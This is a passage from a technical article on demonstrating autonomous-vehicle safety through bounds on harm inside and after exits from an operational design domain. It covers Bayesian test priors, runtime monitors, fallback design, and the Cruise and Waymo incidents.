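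A single exit changes the worst prior, which now assumes that a shuttle meeting the goal would have the lowest possible exit rate. An exit would be very unlikely at that rate, so it becomes strong evidence that the shuttle misses the goal. If the lowest possible rate is $10^{-7}$ per hour and the prior confidence is 90%, the operator needs about 77,000 hours in total, ten times as many as without the exit and well above the 47,000 that the classical calculation requires. If the lowest possible rate is $10^{-8}$, the operator needs about 100,000. An assessor who sets this rate very low to be cautious about the model therefore makes the test much harder to pass after an exit.

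*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the choice of prior can affect the amount of testing required. In its example, a piece of safety software must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. Under a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. The worst prior that gives three ranges of failure rate the same probabilities as the uniform prior requires 46,861. The uniform prior requires over 42,000 fewer tests because of its detailed shape within those ranges, and there may be no evidence for that shape.

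The worst prior also depends on the quantity being calculated. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst prior for confidence in a bound is too optimistic for calculating the expected failure rate, and vice versa. An operator who wants the probability of no exit in the next $T$ hours, which Salako and Muhammad study, has to find the worst prior for that probability.

### When hours are not independent

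A fleet can collect 30,000 hours quickly, but the hours may all come from the same few weeks. Suppose that, on average once in 2,000 hours of service, heavy snow reaches a town and forces every shuttle there out of its certified domain. Each shuttle's exit rate is then five times the bound of $10^{-4}$. A fleet of 100 completes the test in 300 hours, and the chance that no snow falls in that time is 86%. The test should pass such shuttles at most 5% of the time, but it passes them 86% of the time, and every time if it is run in July.

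To estimate how often weather takes shuttles outside the domain, the operator has to count hours or winters in the town, however many shuttles are running. Running more shuttles does help estimate the rate for causes that affect each one separately, such as wrong turns.

Conservative methods can relax the assumption of independence. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the assessor states how confident they are that test outcomes are positively or negatively correlated, and a theorem gives the worst prior over both the failure rate and the correlation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops the same approach. Salako and Muhammad report from this line of work that even small departures from independence can have a significant impact. An operator with no prior knowledge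 about the correlation can't solve this problem by calculation, but it does have weather records, which are better evidence about spells of snow than a general belief about correlation.

### New software and new towns

A count of past exits applies to the software and the place that produced it. After a failure, engineers usually fix the fault. They can then discard the earlier results and repeat the whole test, or keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad cite an older result by Littlewood and Wright that the second approach is more cautious. In the example with the uniform prior, a fresh test needs 4,602 demands. Keeping the failure raises the total to 9,229, so at least 4,627 are still to be run, wherever in the original test the failure occurred.

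For a new version or a new city, Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a confidence that the failure rate will be no worse than before. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to meet the human benchmark at 90% prior confidence. The extra fatality-free miles that version B needs depend on how sure the assessor is about the comparison:

- none, if B is certainly no worse than A;
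- 19 million, if the confidence is 99%;
- 170 million, if the confidence is 80%.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million that A needed because the assessor stated a strong belief that A meets the engineering goal, but for B offered only a comparison with A. A longer flawless record for A can eventually weaken the case for B, because it becomes more plausible that A is exceptionally safe and that B is not in the cases where the comparison is wrong.

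For the shuttle, the corresponding figures for $q$ are about 2,100 hours at 99% confidence and 18,500 at 80%. The fleet of 100 would log those hours in two days and about two weeks respectively, so it could check the exit rate again after a monthly update. The same check for $p$ would take 21 million hours, or 47 years, even at 99% confidence. Counting exits can therefore keep $q$ up to date, at least for causes that don't depend on the season, but $p$ has to be supported by proof and analysis after every release.

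A change need not restart the whole count. New software can affect wrong turns and position errors but not how often it snows, while a move to another town does change the weather. An operator who logs the cause of each exit can keep the part of the record that still applies, but each part then needs its own bound. With no weather exits in 100,000 suitable hours and no software exits in the 30,000 hours since an update, the two bounds add up to $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, and the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. If the update also changed how the shuttle responds to forecasts, the weather count has to restart too.

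Insurers have a similar problem when a robotaxi company enters a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, fits a model to 648 crashes of Waymo cars in four American cities and treats each software release as an abrupt change in risk. The model estimates each city's risk by combining its own crash rate with the average for all four, and the *credibility weight* is the share given to the city's own rate. The weights range from 0.12 for Austin to 0.46 for Phoenix, so even after about 47 million miles in Phoenix, the average still makes up more than half of the estimate. For Miami, before any local experience, the model's 95% interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of about 250.

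The individual city rates are less reliable than the width of that interval. Federal crash reports contain no mileage, so Jang estimates it from Waymo's published totals and assigns Austin 7.3 million miles for the eleven months to April 2026. Waymo's later figures imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026, so Austin's true crash rate was probably well below the 10.15 per million miles that Jang calculates. An exit rate has the same weakness if the operator logs exits carefully but only estimates the hours spent inside $D$.

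### Measuring total harm directly

If a fleet is large enough, its operator can count injuries instead of using the separate bounds. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, November 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind, which comes from Waymo's own safety data. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on the same kinds of streets. They were also in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

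Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, with 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people typically report (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

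This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have in those places. The total includes injuries inside and outside the operational design domain (ODD), so nobody has to decide where the boundary was. For a fleet of this size operating under the same conditions, I would trust a total like this over a product of three estimated bounds.

 

The total rate of harm, $p + qr$, can't be used to predict what happens when conditions change, because different values of $p$, $q$ and $r$ can produce the same total. The shuttle's total is $1.01 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, almost all of it from exits. Another shuttle with $p = 10^{-6}$ and $qr = 10^{-8}$ would have the same total, but nearly all its harm would occur inside $D$. Their injury records would look alike. If both moved to a town where exits were ten times as common, the first shuttle's rate of harm would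 rise almost tenfold, and the second's by about 9%.

Waymo's data has limits of this kind. Waymo says its cities get no appreciable snowfall, so the data contains almost no information about exits caused by snow. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. The comparison covers five cities, while Waymo had 13 operating areas in November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

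The figures also combine all software releases. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from the figures. Waymo says on its data page that recent miles dominate the total and that dividing the data would weaken the statistics. It relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is ready. Deaths are still too rare to yield a separate result. Even if none of the 271.3 million miles had involved a death, the total would be slightly below the 275 million death-free miles that the zero-event rule requires to show a fatality rate as low as the human rate in 2013.

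A small operator can't wait long enough to measure the total rate of harm directly. The fleet of 100 shuttles would need 3 million hours without harm, or almost seven years, to show that harm occurs less than once in a million hours. Splitting the total rate into $q$ and $r$ doesn't help if both are estimated from ordinary service. Showing that $r$ is at most 1% takes 300 harmless exits, which also take 3 million hours at one exit per 10,000 hours. The split saves time only because engineers can measure $r$ by staging exits on a test track, provided that the staged exits resemble the real ones.

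### What disengagement and incident reports record

In road tests of self-driving cars with a safety driver, a *disengagement* is a switch from automated to human control. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, rules required companies to report disengagements during these tests, and California published the records. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, so they may seem a convenient measure of how often a car leaves its operating domain.

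Some disengagements mark exits, for example when the car detects heavy snow and hands over control. But a driver may also take over when the car is well inside its ODD, because the ride is uncomfortable or an unfamiliar traffic pattern makes them nervous. If neither the car nor the driver notices an exit, and nothing goes wrong, there is no disengagement to report. Zhao and colleagues add that drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a better system, so the disengagement rate can fall even if the number of dangerous situations stays the same. A company judged on this rate also has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening.

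Extrapolating a falling trend is also risky. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found the forecasts useful for planning future tests. They advise against using the forecasts to decide whether a car is safe, because the latest update may have broken the trend, and the forecasts won't reflect the change until the next failures occur.

Driverless cars have no safety driver to disengage them, so the public record consists mainly of crash reports. Companies in the United States must report automated-vehicle crashes, but Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that most don't disclose their mileage, and that researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reports as duplicates, events off public roads or incidents that weren't true crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix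 of crash types with that of human drivers, but this doesn't measure rates. Crash data also leaves out the construction-zone incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026, since those incidents, according to the company, caused no collisions or injuries.

To estimate $q$, an operator needs a log of every recognised exit, its cause and the hours spent inside $D$. To estimate how many exits the log misses, people can review randomly chosen hours of recordings. If they find no missed exit in 3,000 hours, the zero-event rule gives an upper bound of $10^{-3}$ per hour on the rate of missed exits that a reviewer could recognise, which is ten times the shuttle's whole allowance. Lowering that bound to $10^{-4}$ takes 30,000 hours of review, as many as the original test.

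## What happens when the system leaves its domain, and will it notice?

A shuttle that detects heavy snow can park within minutes. If it fails to detect the snow, it may drive in it for the rest of the day. The probability of harm after an exit, $r$, is therefore an average over two very different cases. If $m$ is the share of exits that the shuttle misses, then

$$r = m\,r_{\text{missed}} + (1-m)\,r_{\text{detected}}$$

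where $r_{\text{missed}}$ and $r_{\text{detected}}$ are the probabilities that harm follows a missed exit and a detected one.

Suppose the shuttle fails to detect one exit in ten, and that harm follows one in ten missed exits and one in 1,000 detected exits. Then $r$ is 1.09%, and missed exits account for 92% of it. A perfect response to every detected exit would lower $r$ only to 1.0%, while missing just one exit in 100 would lower it to 0.2%. The shuttle can miss at most one exit in eleven if $r$ is to meet the 1% assumed so far.

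An operator who has only upper bounds for the three quantities can use them in the formula, provided that the harm bound for missed exits is at least as high as the one for detected exits. It usually is, but a sudden stop on a fast road can be more dangerous than driving on. In that case, the operator should use the larger of the two harm figures as $r$, which is valid for any $m$.

The average $m$ can hide large differences between causes of exit. Suppose that of 100 exits, 90 come from heavy snow and ten from conditions that the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't mention, such as smoke. The shuttle misses one of the snow exits and nine of the others, so $m$ is 10%. A perfect snow sensor would remove only one of the ten misses.

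The harm figures also depend on how long the shuttle stays outside $D$. If it has a 1% chance of causing harm in each hour outside, $r_{\text{missed}}$ is about 10% when it drives for ten hours after a missed exit, and $r_{\text{detected}}$ is 0.1% when it drives for six minutes after a detected one. An operator who can't improve the sensors could have someone check route conditions every hour. If these checks caught every exit that the shuttle missed, $r_{\text{missed}}$ would fall to at most 1% and $r$ to at most 0.19%.

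### Monitors and false alarms

A *monitor* checks during operation whether the system is still inside $D$. The simplest kind compares each measured value with its limit, for example speed with the certified maximum. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces $m$ but produces more false alarms, and these matter more than they may seem to because exits are so rare.

Suppose the monitor checks once per second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. That is 0.0036 false alarms per hour, or one every 23 days if the shuttle runs twelve hours a day. With one real exit in 10,000 hours, there are 36 false alarms for every exit. If each false alarm makes the shuttle stop in traffic, and one such stop in 100,000 causes harm, false alarms cause harm at a rate of $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. This harm counts towards the inside bound $p$ because the shuttle is inside $D$ at the time, and the rate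 is more than three times the $10^{-8}$ that the operator has claimed.

### An unusual input is not an exit

Many monitors raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the system's training data. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that such an alarm often has no direct connection to the safety guarantee. If a car's camera records an odd-looking image of a stop sign, it isn't clear how much this undermines a proof that the car will avoid collisions.

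The camera image can be unusual while the shuttle is well inside $D$. For example, someone might cover a stop sign with stickers on a street where the shuttle uses its map to stop at every junction, so the guarantee doesn't depend on reading the sign. The shuttle can also leave $D$ while its speed reading, camera images and map position all look normal. If a garage fits slightly larger tyres, the wheels turn more slowly at any given speed, so the shuttle underestimates its speed and can exceed the certified speed.

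An operator who uses an unusual-input detector as an exit monitor has to measure $m$ against actual exits, because a detector that catches 99% of strange images may still miss most exits if they come from worn brakes or wrong tyres.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Ruchkin and colleagues start from the proof and monitor the conditions on which it depends. Their method, confidence composition, has three steps.

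The first is to verify the system under explicit assumptions. For a system controlled by a neural network, engineers divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and try to prove safety for each box. The assumption $A$ consists of all the boxes where the proof succeeds, and it serves as a certified domain. Because $A$ is usually too complicated to monitor as a whole, the engineers split it into parts joined by "and" or "or". For example, a guarantee might need both good grip and a working camera, or at least one of two redundant sensors.

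In the second step, they build a monitor for each part. It outputs a *confidence* between 0 and 1, which is an estimate of the probability that this part of the assumption holds, given the observations so far. A monitor is *calibrated* if its confidence matches the actual frequency, so that the assumption holds in 80% of the cases where the output is 0.8. Raw outputs seldom match this well. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with Platt scaling, which replaces each output $x$ by

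$$x' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c \log\frac{x}{1-x} + d}}$$

and chooses the constants $c$ and $d$ to fit a set of recordings in which someone knows whether the assumption held. The fitting can penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

The third step combines the two confidences. If the guarantee needs both parts, the simplest way is to multiply the confidences, $M = M_1 M_2$. Engineers can develop the two monitors separately, without recordings of both running together.

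### What the combined confidence guarantees

Two measures describe how far a confidence $M$ can be wrong about an event $A$. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the confidence and the true frequency. The *conservative calibration error* is the largest amount by which the confidence is too high:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{ECE}(M, A) &= \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\Pr(A \mid M) - M\bigr|\\
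\mathrm{CCE}(M, A) &= \max_x\,\bigl[x - \Pr(A \mid M = x)\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

Ruchkin and colleagues prove a bound on each when $M$ serves as a prediction of safety itself:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{ECE}(M, \text{safe}) &\le e_1 + e_2 + e_3\\
\mathrm{CCE}(M, \text{safe}) &\le \mathrm{CCE}(M, A)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $e_3$ is the expected calibration error of $M$ as a prediction of whether the assumptions hold. The other two terms limit how often the system stays safe in cases the proof does not cover. The term $e_1$ applies when the model does not allow the real behaviour, and $e_2$ applies when the model allows it but the assumptions fail.

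The first bound is therefore useful only if the system is nearly always unsafe once it leaves the domain. A shuttle with an $r$ of 1% stays safe after 99% of exits, so $e_1 + e_2$ is at least 0.99 and the bound is almost vacuous. Even a monitor that recognised every exit perfectly would predict this shuttle's crashes poorly, because so few exits lead to one.

The second bound has no such requirement. If the confidence $x$ is too high by at most $e$, the assumptions hold with probability at least $x - e$. The system is safe whenever they hold, so it is safe with probability at least $x - e$. This bound treats every exit as unsafe, which is the same as setting $r = 1$.

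Ruchkin and colleagues make two independence assumptions to bound the error of the product. The first is that, given the combined confidence, whether one part of the monitored assumption holds is independent of whether the other does. The second is that the combined confidence adds no information about either part beyond what that part's own monitor provides. The bound on expected error also requires that knowing the combined confidence does not increase the variance of either monitor. They found the first assumption roughly true in their experiments, but warn that the product may not be cautious if both parts can fail from a shared cause.

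When parts can fail from a shared cause, treating their failures as independent can make a guarantee look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on how the parts combine. Suppose snow spoils both of the shuttle's cameras at once, 10% of the time, and nothing else affects them. If the guarantee needs both cameras, assuming they fail independently gives an 81% chance that it holds. The true figure is 90%, so the estimate is cautious. If one working camera is enough, the same assumption gives 99%, which is too high because the true figure is still 90%.

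Even with independence, the guarantee from the product is weak. If the two monitors are never wrong by more than $e_1$ and $e_2$ (now standing for their calibration errors), then

$$\Pr(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \mid M_1M_2 = x) \ge (x - e_1)(x - e_2)$$

as long as neither bracket is negative. With errors of 0.05 each, a combined confidence of 99% guarantees only 88%. Ruchkin and colleagues prove these bounds for two assumptions and leave larger numbers to future work.

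### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

The method was tested on two simulated systems. In the first, an underpowered car must climb a hill within 110 steps by first backing up the opposite slope to gain speed. The proof assumes that the starting position and sensor noise lie in a verified range, and that the car moves as it would on the gentler of two possible hills. On average, half of the runs used the steeper hill. The second system is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. On average, a fin jammed in a third of its runs and limited how sharply it could turn.

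The table gives two scores for how well the monitor predicts safety. The ranking score is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The calibration error is the expected error defined above.

| Monitor | Mountain car, ranking | Mountain car, calibration error | Underwater vehicle, ranking | Underwater vehicle, calibration error |
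|---|---|---|---|---|
| State or starting conditions only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Model consistency only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

On both systems, the product ranked cases better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need recordings of both monitors together, and this extra data helped mainly with the underwater vehicle.

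These scores are far from what a shuttle needs. If the confidences in safe and unsafe cases followed two bell curves of equal width, then at a ranking score of 0.82, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe cases would also raise an alarm in about half of the safe ones. The individual monitors were also poorly calibrated at some confidence levels. For the mountain car, the largest calibration errors were about 0.16 and 0.32, so a combined confidence of 99% would guarantee a probability of only 56%.

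Penalising overconfidence during calibration made logistic regression more cautious on both systems, but it made the product of the monitors' confidences more cautious only on the underwater vehicle. There, the product's largest overconfidence about safety fell from 0.18 to below zero. On the mountain car it stayed at 0.18, because one monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using confidence monitors as an early warning and leaving the final judgement to something else.

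In both systems, violated assumptions were also an unusually reliable sign of failure. When the assumptions did not hold, the mountain car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%, so $r$ was 82% and 94%, respectively.

### Monitors learned from simulation

When nobody has a list of assumptions, engineers can learn a monitor from simulation data. They run the whole system in a simulator under many conditions, treat it as a black box, and record which runs become unsafe. A learning program then uses quantities that the vehicle can observe, such as rain, time of day and recent steering, to find a rule that predicts when the system is about to leave its domain. The engineers search for runs in which the rule is wrong, add them to the data and learn a new rule.

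Simulation can reveal a domain boundary that no one wrote down. For example, it might show that a camera-based controller drifts when the sun is low and the road is wet. But the accuracy of that boundary depends on the simulator, and a simulator that doesn't model smoke will never produce an exit caused by smoke.

An operator can test any monitor by staging exits from the domain. If the monitor detects all of 29 independent staged exits, its miss rate $m$ is at most 10% for exits of that kind, with 95% confidence. Showing that $m$ is at most 1% with the same confidence takes 299 staged exits, all detected.

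Published work on real streets has not reached that stage. Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker (2026), in *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios*, train a neural network to recognise cones, barriers and other roadworks objects in camera images. From each image they calculate the distance to the nearest such object, the probability that roadworks are present, and a risk score that combines the two and accounts for workers and moving machinery. They tried the method on two scenarios, one where the roadworks are on a straight road and one where they appear suddenly after a turn. They judged the results by inspection and report that the method can detect exits in advance, but two scenarios can't establish a value for $m$.

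To stop a single bad image from causing an alarm, they smooth the signals with an exponential moving average. If $z_t$ is the latest value, the smoothed signal is

$$s_t = a z_t + (1 - a)s_{t-1}$$

where $a$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Smoothing delays real alarms too. Suppose $a$ is 0.2, the camera takes ten images a second, and the probability of roadworks jumps from 0 to 1 at a bend. The smoothed signal takes 1.1 seconds to pass 0.9, and in that time a shuttle at 30 km/h travels about 9 metres.

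### Switching to a simpler controller

A *fallback* is the behaviour a system switches to when it has left $D$ or is about to. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and others. It combines a complex controller that does the job well but that nobody can verify with a simple controller that does less but has been proven safe. A switch selects which one controls the system.

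Let $F$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the system to a safe state. At each decision, the switch leaves the complex controller in charge only if every state the system could reach before the next decision is also in $F$. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over while it can still bring the system to a safe state. The system therefore stays safe whatever the complex controller does, so the proof has to cover only the switch and the simple controller. For the shuttle, the complex controller might be a large neural network and the simple one a program that brakes in a straight line.

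Simplex protects against bad decisions by the complex controller, but it helps less when the system leaves its domain in a way that affects both controllers. If the shuttle brakes at 2 m/s² from 30 km/h, it needs about 17 metres to stop. On a surface that allows only half that deceleration, it needs 35 metres, and a switch still set for 17 metres will act too late. The fallback has to rely on assumptions that still hold after the likely exits, such as that grip is no better than the worst the town has ever recorded.

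### How early the alarm must come

The fallback takes time, and the inside bound $p$ applies only until the exit. An operator who wants the fallback to finish while the bound still holds has to set the alarm some distance inside the edge of $D$. If a condition can worsen at a rate of at most $\rho$, the monitor takes up to $t_m$ to raise an alarm, and the fallback takes up to $t_f$ to finish, then

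$$\text{alarm level} = \text{limit} - \rho\,(t_m + t_f)$$

Suppose the shuttle's domain allows up to 10 mm of snow on the road, and snow builds up by at most 0.5 mm a minute. The monitor takes two minutes and parking takes six. The snow can deepen by 4 mm in those eight minutes, so the alarm must sound at 6 mm. The shuttle will sometimes park when the snow would have stopped at 7 mm, which interrupts service unnecessarily. If snow can build up by more than 1.25 mm a minute, no alarm level leaves enough time, and the operator has to act on the forecast.

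The shuttle gets no gradual warning of roadworks around a bend, so it has to approach slowly enough to stop once it sees them. If it sees them from 20 metres away, takes one second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², it can stop in time from about 26 km/h. The extra 1.1 seconds of smoothing lowers that speed to about 20 km/h.

### Where to stop

An automated vehicle's fallback aims for a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping. Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue in a 2021 paper that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of such conditions, because faults during a trip can leave it with very different abilities. A shuttle might first try to reach its next regular stop and let the passengers off. If it can no longer follow its route, it might pull over to the kerb. If it can't detect the kerb, it might stop in its lane.

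The last option needs little more than brakes, but it is also the most dangerous, and it can dominate $r_{\text{detected}}$ even if the shuttle seldom uses it:

| Final state | Share of detected exits | Probability of harm | Contribution to $r_{\text{detected}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular stop | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Kerb | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Traffic lane | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |

The total is about 0.07%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the one exit in 100 that ends in a traffic lane.

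### Cruise, October 2023

The hierarchy also depends on the vehicle correctly identifying the safe option. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the American road safety agency, the driverless car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. It should then have stayed where it was, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over out of traffic, which pulled her forward.

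The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), according to Cruise's summary of an outside review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. She was injured but survived. Fox Business reports in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* that the engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors behind the car's decision to keep moving: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had struck her, and was wrong about its own position.

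Whether the car was outside its operating domain is debatable. It was on a city street of the kind it was built for, but it is hard to believe that anyone had validated its behaviour with a person underneath it. Either way, the car detected that something serious had happened and began pulling over, a standard fallback, which made the injury worse. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking traffic, so an estimate of $r_{\text{detected}}$ from ordinary stops would not have revealed the problem.

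The formula can allow for such errors by splitting detected exits again. If the vehicle chooses the wrong response to a share $k$ of them,

$$r_{\text{detected}} = k\,r_{\text{wrong}} + (1-k)\,r_{\text{right}}$$

If a wrong response leads to harm half the time, fewer than one in 500 detected exits can receive a wrong response if $r_{\text{detected}}$ is to stay below 0.1%. An operator would therefore have to test whether the monitor identifies the type of event correctly, as well as whether it raises an alarm.

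### Waymo, 2026

Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway in 2026. Waymo describes the first cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

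If $D$ excludes closed lanes, each of these entries is an exit from $D$. The filing gives two causes for the events in May. One is failure to recognise the construction zone, which is a missed exit and raises $m$. The other is that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car can then detect the cones and still drive between them, which raises $r_{\text{detected}}$. The filing joins the causes with "and/or" and does not give the number of cars each one affected.

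In a separate recall from the same spring, the problem was more clearly the car's response to flooding than its ability to detect it, so a better flood sensor would not have fixed it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on faster roads could detect a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, and slow down without stopping.

Waymo's software update for construction zones addressed both causes. It improved recognition of the zones, gave them a higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also made more remote help available to cars that entered a zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 affected vehicles that could drive without a human had the update.

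Entries into closed lanes continued, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Also that November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, even for testing, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets but, as Sataua reports, continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

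On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, which according to Rivers appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a second recall filed the same day. That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic, and the officer was then temporarily obstructed.

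Roadworks can cause a similar problem, because a lane closure often continues for some distance after the last visible sign or cone. A monitor that uses only recent images will report that the closure has ended. With the smoothing described earlier, the roadworks signal falls from 1 to below 0.1 just over a second after the last cone disappears. To avoid this, the monitor has to keep treating the lane as closed until there is positive evidence that it has reopened.

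Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane events behind the November recall. Even if the events were independent, this would show only that $r$ is at most about 24%, with 95% confidence. Three happened on the same day, so the evidence is probably weaker. The events also happened after an update meant to prevent them, so an operator who installs a similar fix should measure $m$ again before relying on a lower value.

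## How large should the certified domain be?

An operator whose shuttle handles exits badly can improve the fallback, or it can enlarge the certified domain, $D$, so that the shuttle leaves it less often. However, the inside bound $p$ has to hold in every condition $D$ contains, so adding a harder condition can raise $p$ but never lower it.

Suppose the operator is choosing among three nested domains. The smallest excludes all snow, the middle one excludes only heavy snow, and the largest includes heavy snow too. The last three columns of the table show the bound on harm per hour, $p + qr$, for three values of $r$, the probability that an exit leads to harm.

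| Domain | $p$ per hour | $q$ per hour | Harm if $r = 1$ | Harm if $r = 10^{-2}$ | Harm if $r = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Light snow | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Heavy snow | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |

With the shuttle's usual $r$ of $10^{-2}$, the middle domain is about ten times safer than either of the others. With the smallest domain, almost all the harm occurs after the shuttle leaves it, while with the largest, almost all the harm occurs inside.

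A better fallback favours a smaller domain. The smallest of the three domains is safest when $r$ is below $10^{-5}$, and the largest is safest when $r$ is above about 10%. An operator who has to set $r$ to 1 should therefore choose the largest. An operator with an excellent fallback can choose the smallest, but its shuttle will have to stop about once every twelve weeks if it runs twelve hours a day. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, which also uses an autonomous shuttle as its example, notes that analysts may have to trade off the scope of the domain against the tasks the vehicle performs.

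The value of $r$ probably differs across the three domains. A shuttle that leaves the smallest domain usually meets light snow, in which it can probably still park safely. If only one such exit in 1,000 led to harm, the smallest domain would be as safe as the middle one.

The largest domain also looks worse than it is, because a single $p$ applies the risk of heavy snow to every hour of the year. Philip Koopman and colleagues have proposed dividing an operational design domain (ODD) into *micro-ODDs*, each with its own driving behaviour. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes one of their examples, in which the vehicle drives more slowly and carefully on icy roads. The operator could also give each micro-ODD its own inside bound. If heavy snow fills one hour in 1,000, with a $p$ of $10^{-5}$ then and $10^{-8}$ otherwise, the average is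 $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Adding the risk from exits brings the total to $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which makes the largest domain over 30 times safer than the middle one. The average depends on the climate, but even ten times as much heavy snow would raise the total only to $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

### Drawing the boundary from data

Engineers often can't list the conditions a system will meet, or how those conditions interact, before it operates. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain afterwards from recordings. Each recorded state is a point with one coordinate per condition, such as speed or altitude. After removing near-duplicates, they place a bell-shaped function around each remaining point $x_i$ and combine the functions into a score between 0 and 1:

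$$
\begin{aligned}
a_i(x) &= \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{w_{ik}^2}\right)\\
A(x) &= 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - a_i(x)\bigr)
\end{aligned}
$$

A state that scores 0.6 from each of two recorded points, and 0 from the rest, has a combined score of $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. The widths $w_{ik}$ depend on the distance to the nearest other point. Points in well-covered regions get wide functions that cover the gaps between them, while isolated points get narrow ones.

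If the data includes states marked as outside the domain, the algorithm finds any that score too high and narrows the functions responsible. It then sets the membership threshold using recordings held back from the earlier steps. If future states resemble the recorded ones, the threshold wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of the states that belong in the domain.

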